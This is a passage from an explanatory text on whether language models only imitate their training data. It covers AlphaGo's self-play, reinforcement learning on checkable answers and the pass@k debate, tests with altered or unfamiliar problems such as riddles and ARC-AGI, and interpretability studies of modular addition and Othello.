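A copy of this network then improved through reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Training now favored moves that won, whether or not a person would have played them. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

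Next, the researchers trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When they trained it on human games, the network memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same winner. They solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each.

Finally, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which builds up a branching record of possible continuations. From the current position, the program runs thousands of simulations. At each step within a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

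Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of trying move a in position s, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(s, a) is the probability that the network trained on human games gives the move. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, N(s, a) is the number that tried the move, and c is a constant, set to 5 in AlphaGo. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. It then updates Q for every move in that simulation. After the last simulation, it plays the move it tried most often.

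The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has tried little. Suppose the human-trained network gives a move a probability of 0.1%. After 100 simulations, the bonus for this untried move is 5 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.05, which is too small to matter much. After 10,000 simulations, it is 0.5, enough for the search to try the move unless another already has an estimated win rate of about 75%. If the move turns out well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. The human-trained network therefore affects which moves the search tries first, but a long enough search can override it.

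The network trained to imitate human moves guided the search better than its stronger copy, which was trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that people play a wide variety of promising moves, which gives the search a useful range of options, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

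### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised commentators. According to Google's account of the match, the chance that a human would have played it was 1 in 10,000. The account gives no source for this estimate, but AlphaGo included a network trained on human games to predict human moves. On Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo, Lee is quoted as saying that he had thought of the program as merely a machine for calculating probabilities until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative.

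The human-trained network, playing alone at a temperature near 0, would never have chosen such a move. AlphaGo could find it because search and the value estimates let the program judge moves by the positions they led to rather than by how often people play them.

Still, a person could have played the move. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated odds of 1 in 10,000, and he won that game.

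### Learning without human games

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data can impose a ceiling on a system that learns from it. They gave their network only the rules, and it started by playing at random. For any position, it produced a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who would win.

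The program played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before every move. Because the search looked ahead, it usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result of the game, pₐ is the network's probability for move a, and πₐ is the search's probability for the same move, based on how often the search tried it. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 50%, training moved the network's probability towards 50%. The improved network then made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Google DeepMind (2017) describes the program as becoming "its own teacher".

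The second part of the formula is the cross-entropy loss that developers use for next-token prediction. So AlphaGo Zero also learned partly by prediction, but it predicted the results of its own search instead of human choices. A system that learns by prediction is not limited to human level if its prediction targets keep improving.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was stronger within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later preferred variations that nobody had known.

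Removing the search shows how much of each program's strength was in the network:

| Program | Game | Rating of the network alone | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | Go | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 |

The first column covers networks that simply play their most probable move. For AlphaGo, the second column also includes the value network. AlphaZero is DeepMind's later program for several games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project based on it. The chess ratings come from the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, and the Go ratings use a different scale.

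Search made every program much stronger. But AlphaGo Zero's network without search was rated almost as high as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. Training had given the later network much of the ability that the earlier program got from search. Practice may similarly let chess players recognize good moves that they once had to calculate.

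Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won. A program can therefore easily play millions of games and get a reliable result from every one, whereas medicine and business provide no comparable way to practice.

### Rewarding language models for correct answers

Mathematics and programming come closer, because a computer can often check an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such checks helped make reinforcement learning central to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

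The developer collects problems with known answers, or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives every attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, training then gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r stands for the rewards of all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts, including any unnecessary or mistaken steps, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones.

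Unlike low-temperature sampling, this method can correct an error that most of the model's sources share. In the earlier chess example, 60% of players made the same blunder, so a vote chose it. Rewarding only the best move would train the model to favour that move instead.

However, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability, where it most needs new methods, therefore provide no reward to learn from. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because one side won every game, and because search found better moves than the network did on its own.

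### More ability, or more reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives language models new abilities or makes them more consistent at what they could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the question by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them were correct, the estimate is

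pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts were correct. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A model can improve on a single attempt while getting worse on many. Imagine a test with two problems:

| | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
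|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5, on difficult competition mathematics and tested it on problems that it had not trained on:

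| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 contest problems from 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5 solved 23 with enough attempts, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The results for programming were similar, although the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had not.

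Lucky guesses could inflate such numbers, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest contest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. In one case, it calculated a negative number of residents in a town, rejected this as impossible, and tried other approaches until it got the right answer. The base model could already correct itself occasionally, although people often credit reinforcement learning with this ability.

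Yue and colleagues conclude that, with current methods, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. They suggest that language allows too many possible outputs for a model to explore blindly, so it has to rely on what it learned from text to find correct answers. Most outputs that depart from what it learned are nonsense, which training discourages.

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. In this comparison, a distilled model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given, so imitation extended what the model could do, while reinforcement learning did not.

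The evidence for a strict limit is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On an easier mathematics test, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning methods Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Their main comparisons also used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so the results may not apply to the much larger training runs behind current leading models.

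Reliability is also part of expertise. An engineer who gets one calculation in 256 right is not an expert, even if a colleague could pick out the correct one. On long tasks, improvements in the reliability of each step compound. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task on 36% of attempts. This can make a practically impossible task feasible without teaching the model any new kind of step. In this example, pass@256 would rise from about 0.02% to nearly 100%.

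### Can models learn to combine skills?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by making a model better at the smaller tasks they depend on. It cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. The best-known reply of this kind is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), from researchers at NVIDIA, who trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

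*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 paper by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, found that models can learn to combine skills. Suppose a model can reverse a word and can replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but can't reliably do one after the other. If f and g are the two operations, combining them means computing f(g(x)). The researchers used artificial tasks so that they knew which skills the model had. This also made it easier to tell a new combination from something the model had already seen in its training text.

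*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to real problems by joining them in pairs, so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems, so the benefit of training carried over to longer chains.

However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to what reinforcement learning can add. In its experiments, models were tested on chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer fed into the next. If a model had seen some two-part chains during fine-tuning, reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. If it had seen only the individual problems, reinforcement learning on the same chains brought no improvement, even though the model had all the necessary skills. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan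 and colleagues' result, and suggest that the details of the setting matter.

The two results may be compatible if reinforcement learning can extend a way of combining skills once the model occasionally succeeds at it, but works poorly when the model never does. This would also explain why the choice of problems matters so much. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helped less with combining them.

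The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared competing explanations for one model's gains on hard competition problems. It attributes the gains to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If this is right, most of each solution comes from what the model learned by prediction, but whether it works depends on the few choices that reinforcement learning changed.

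### What this means for arguments about imitation

Developers train today's leading models with both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, so a model's success at a difficult task doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough. The same is true of the mathematical proofs that AI systems have found. Defenders of next-token prediction need evidence from base models. A small base model could solve 69% of competition problems within 256 attempts, though someone had to check the answers to find the correct ones. That result is more relevant to their case than a finished product's higher score.

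Reinforcement learning also limits two of the critics' arguments. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at temperature 1 can't outperform its best source, but their proof assumes that training makes the model's probabilities equal the average of its sources. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities, so the proof doesn't apply to models trained with it. McBride argues that models favour familiar ideas because those are common in the training text, but a reward can make an uncommon answer the most probable one.

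Reinforcement learning needs a source of reward. A computer can provide it by checking a calculation or running a program, but it can't check whether a business strategy will succeed in ten years. For questions like that, developers often rely on people's ratings, and a model that learns from those ratings can also learn the raters' mistakes.

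## Do models fail when familiar problems are changed?

If a model answers a question correctly only because the question resembles something in its training text, changing the question should make the model fail. Researchers can change a problem so that it looks less familiar but needs the same reasoning, or so that it looks just as familiar but has a different answer. A student who understands the original problem can solve both versions, while one who has only memorised it will get stuck on the first and give the old answer to the second.

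A lower score on an altered problem doesn't prove that a model has only memorised the familiar version. Most people who understand addition would make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. Passing doesn't prove that a model can solve unfamiliar problems either, because it may have trained on similar alterations, especially if the researchers published their test before the developer collected the training data.

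### Replacing one fragment with another

To predict which changes will cause trouble, we need an exact definition of resemblance. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching as replacing one fragment of an input with another that behaved the same way in training. Imagine a learner that knows no geography and sees only three examples:

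| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lyon, country, currency | euro |
| Marseille, country, currency | euro |
| Lyon, country, anthem | La Marseillaise |

"Lyon, country" and "Marseille, country" led to the same answer in the one context they share, "currency". If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can correctly answer "Marseille, country, anthem", which it has never seen. Answering takes two steps (find the country, then its anthem), but the learner can get it right without representing the question as two steps.

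One shared context is weak evidence. If the training data also included "Berlin, country, currency" with the answer "euro", the same method would give Berlin the French anthem. Chang and colleagues therefore count the contexts, k, in which two fragments gave the same answer, and require that the fragments never gave different answers in the same context. An input is inside the coverage of the training data, at strength k, if a chain of such substitutions connects it to a training example. Outside coverage, a learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for an answer. For example, "Lyon, country, flag" is outside if no French city ever appeared with "flag".

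The researchers tested this by training GPT-2 from scratch on an artificial two-step task with 50 symbols. One random table mapped the first two symbols to a hidden intermediate symbol, and another mapped that symbol and the third one to the answer. The training examples used only 70% of the entries in each table. With 10,000 examples, accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Inside coverage, accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts.

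The result outside coverage should not count heavily against the model, because nobody could have worked out a missing entry in a random table. Its frequent failures inside coverage are more revealing. With 5,000 examples, every test question that combined familiar pieces had at least one supporting context, so an ideal learner could have answered them all, but GPT-2 needed about 20,000 examples.

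Chang and colleagues proved that, for n symbols, the number of examples needed grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

If the learner needs two supporting contexts, the exponent is 2.25. The researchers measured 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by almost five. Models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters gave similar exponents. This may help explain why models struggle with rare combinations of common things, because few contexts show how those things behave together.

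Substitution can also fail when one piece of information affects the answer in two ways. Suppose a train station and the day of the week determine a fare zone, and the zone and the passenger's age determine the price. If station A on Monday and station B on Saturday are in the same zone, a learner can safely swap them. But if there is also a weekend discount, the swap gives the wrong price even though the zone is right.

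On an artificial task with this structure, GPT-2 did not fully generalise even after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar pieces. A much larger model did no better. GPT-2 reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had learned a separate version of the intermediate step for each value of the symbol that mattered twice.

Writing out intermediate steps helped more with long chains than with the two-path task. When Chang and colleagues trained models to give the intermediate symbols before the answer, the data needed grew with the number of symbols at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. For three steps, doubling that number multiplied the data needed by about 3.4 instead of 6. On the two-path task, accuracy improved but remained imperfect.

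Chang and colleagues allow that networks may generalise in ways other than substitution. A learner can use a general property of an operation. For example, anyone who knows that order doesn't matter in addition can get 58 + 17 from 17 + 58. A learner can also reuse an operation in different places, as people do when they carry digits in every column of a long sum. The researchers deliberately removed both kinds of regularity by using a different random table for each step. Language and arithmetic are full of such regularities, so the experiment measures what substitution can achieve alone, and we can't use it to predict where a commercial model will fail.

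### Ciphers, number systems and kiwis

Researchers who study commercial models rarely know exactly what is in the training data, so they usually compare common tasks with rare ones. McBride's figures on birthdays and ciphers came from one such study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by McCoy and colleagues. The study also varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was improbable, although both required the same decoding procedure.

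In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. On the cipher, it did almost as well on improbable messages as GPT-4 had done on probable ones. Probability still made a large difference, with o1's accuracy ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

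In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the assumptions behind 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100, and to judge chess openings with the starting squares of the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked simpler questions to check whether the models understood the new rules. GPT-4 and the other models often did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures tied to the familiar conditions.

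*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the idea to a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's score fell by less than one percentage point. Scores also varied between versions, which the researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Luck alone would cause some of that variation, however, since a model with a 90% chance of solving each problem will usually score between 84% and 96% on a set of 100.

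Adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy more, by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and about 17 for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

Current models handle comparable tasks far better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) included 40 sets of mathematical and rule-following questions, each with four versions of the same question. Some require manipulating symbols by rule while ignoring their usual meaning. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each. The questions differ from those used in 2023 and 2024, but a model that still depended heavily on familiar names and numbers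 would be very unlikely to do this well.

### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee and colleagues, made puzzles bigger instead of rewording them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 15 take 32,767. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles but failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

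In a widely shared reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the largest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of travellers must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen noticed that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study had counted models as failing when they didn't solve those puzzles. When he asked for a short program to generate the Hanoi moves, instead of the moves themselves, models succeeded with 15 disks.

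*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supported both sides. Once the researchers removed the impossible river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it in stages. Since eight disks take only 255 moves, output limits can't fully explain the failures.

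Compounding errors explain part of the remaining failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish the Tower of Hanoi puzzle on 88% of attempts with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues addressed this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by splitting a 20-disk puzzle into single moves. They gave a small OpenAI model the rule for choosing each move and used a vote among several attempts to select it. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. This shows that a model that fails on the long version can still be capable of each step when given the rule, but not that it would discover the rule itself.

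### Riddles without the trick

The tests so far make familiar problems less familiar or longer. *The Riddle Riddle*, a paper by researchers at Princeton University, instead keeps problems looking familiar but removes the difficulty. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays for one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

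The researchers made 30 such pairs and gave each riddle to nine models ten times. They also gave each of 100 people three real riddles and three altered ones, and excluded riddles that a participant already knew.

| | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
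| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91% of the cases where models got an altered riddle wrong, they answered as if it had a trick when it didn't. People more often made the reverse mistake of taking a real riddle literally.

To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each original and asked for the rest word for word. The two models that had memorized the most, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. A model that had memorized a riddle well was more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. This is some of the clearest evidence that retrieval can interfere with reading the question.

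However, none of the models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt called for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the test measured something close to a first reaction. Some altered riddles also end with the original question of how the situation is possible, and this strange wording might lead a careful reader to suspect a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost only 10 points, so a model can memorize the old answer and still usually avoid repeating it when it no longer applies.

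### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

An altered problem is always based on a familiar one. In 2019, the computer scientist François Chollet tried to avoid this by creating ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each follow a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the series as a test of how efficiently a system learns something new. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

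A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and that year's winning entry scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. For a level that a model completes, the score is

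(human actions / model actions)²

up to a limit slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25% for the level. The Foundation included a game only if at least two of ten people with no training for it had finished every level. At the release, the best leading model scored 0.5%.

Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second setup.

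The difference between the two setups caused an argument about what the score measures. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributed the score to the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI had already raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve all six levels of one game when it kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. With the official setup, no leading model had got past the first level of that game.

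The harness clearly matters, but it gives the model no guidance on how to play. It gives the model access to its reasoning from a few moves earlier, which human players also remember. Astra scored 62.7% without this memory, and even a failure would have been weak evidence about whether it could understand a new game.

A more serious doubt is that models may have trained on similar puzzles. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 on the older grid puzzles, the model correctly matched the numbers in the grid to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The Foundation concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. Developers can also generate and check millions of similar puzzles, and training on them would put the official puzzles within or close to what the model has already seen. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made this harder by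 keeping most of the games private and giving them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry, built on an open Qwen model, that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. In a new game, the agent guesses a rule, tests it with a few actions, and writes the confirmed and rejected rules in files it can consult later. Frieder did not train the network on the test games, so anything the agent learned about them had to come from its notes and recent experience. Its experiments may still follow patterns learned in training, but the rules it discovers are new to it.

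### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Models that can master an unfamiliar game still make elementary mistakes. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote new questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. They kept a question only if at least one leading model got it wrong at least once and at least three of four people got it right. They wrote variations that changed the names, order or layout but tested the same skill. The final test has 136 families of four questions.

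Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but it scores only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure of consistency. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

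| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Much of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with an independent 2% chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than 72% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time.

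The variations were about as hard as the originals. The originals were also new, so this isn't a comparison of familiar and unfamiliar questions, but it does show that models rarely lacked the skill altogether. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variation, while the other three questions caused few problems.

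Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. These mistakes occurred in less than 1% of all attempts, although only some of the questions made them possible.

### A passing weakness, or one that people share?

Many of these failures have faded quickly, and this seems to be largely because models now reason more before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual questions it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model's immediate answer may depend heavily on what a question resembles. Longer reasoning gives it a chance to detect that something has changed, but does not fix a misread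 picture. The low scores in *The Riddle Riddle* are therefore weak evidence about what the same models can do when they reason at length.

Developers can also train on published tests and their imitations, which makes progress look faster than it is, while researchers keep searching for questions that current models get wrong, which makes it look slower. Kelly and colleagues selected every question this second way, so their scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the questions, and even the best of these newer models failed on some. A rare but repeatable mistake can matter more than a high average score when a program handles thousands of invoices without supervision.

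People are not perfectly consistent either. They correctly answered 91% of the original questions in the final test, but only 80% before Kelly and colleagues removed questions that many people got wrong. If a person's mistakes were independent, 91% accuracy would give only about a 21% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so we can't directly compare their consistency with the models'. Some of their mistakes were also the kind that critics attribute to pattern matching. When asked about a treaty for an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Like the people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study who thought the coffee would get colder, they seem to have answered a more familiar question.

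But people and models tend to get different questions wrong. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. *The Riddle Riddle* found opposite weaknesses too. This makes the models' errors hard to anticipate, because a person checking the work will tend to look most carefully at the parts people find difficult.

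A model that gives the old answer to a changed riddle has probably been misled by the riddle's resemblance to the original. The same model may answer the next changed riddle correctly, so one failure does not show that it has no other method. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have worked it out or may have learned from enough similar alterations. Researchers have to look at what happens inside the network to tell which.

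## Do models store answers or learn procedures?

A developer can read every number in a trained network, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they do. Researchers have developed ways to work this out, first on small networks trained for a single task and later on full language models.

### How researchers look inside a network

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which updates it. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

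Researchers test what the activations contain by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict a fact from them, such as which squares of a game board are empty. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information. But the network might not use it, and a powerful probe might compute the fact itself. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps to rule out the second possibility.

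An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers alter some activations partway through a calculation and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They may switch off a component or replace its activity with its activity on a different input, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads.

Other researchers estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. This can suggest whether the model relied on documents that contain the answer or on documents that show a method.

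### A network that adds by rotation

One of the clearest examples of a learned procedure comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 = 37.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on most of the others, so it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

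The researchers worked out the network's method from its parameters and activations. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. A full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. If each unit is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. The total is 477.9 degrees, and removing a full turn leaves 117.9, the angle for 37.

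In practice, the network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The number k sets how far the angle turns per unit. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network used five larger values of k, which separate neighbouring answers much better:

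| k | Turn per unit | Score for 37 | Score for 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 111.5° | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 130.6° | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 133.8° | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 165.7° | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total, if all five count equally | | 5 | −1.97 |

When the researchers removed these five rotations, performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

The rotations had developed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network before the jump would have concluded that it had only memorised answers, although it was already building a general method.

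Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. The modular addition case shows that training on examples can produce an exact procedure, but not that it usually does.

### Learning a board from lists of moves

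In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves does not give directly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, such as "A4", in order, without the rules or the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

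To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

A probe could read the colour of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, and checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where memorising past games would not have helped.

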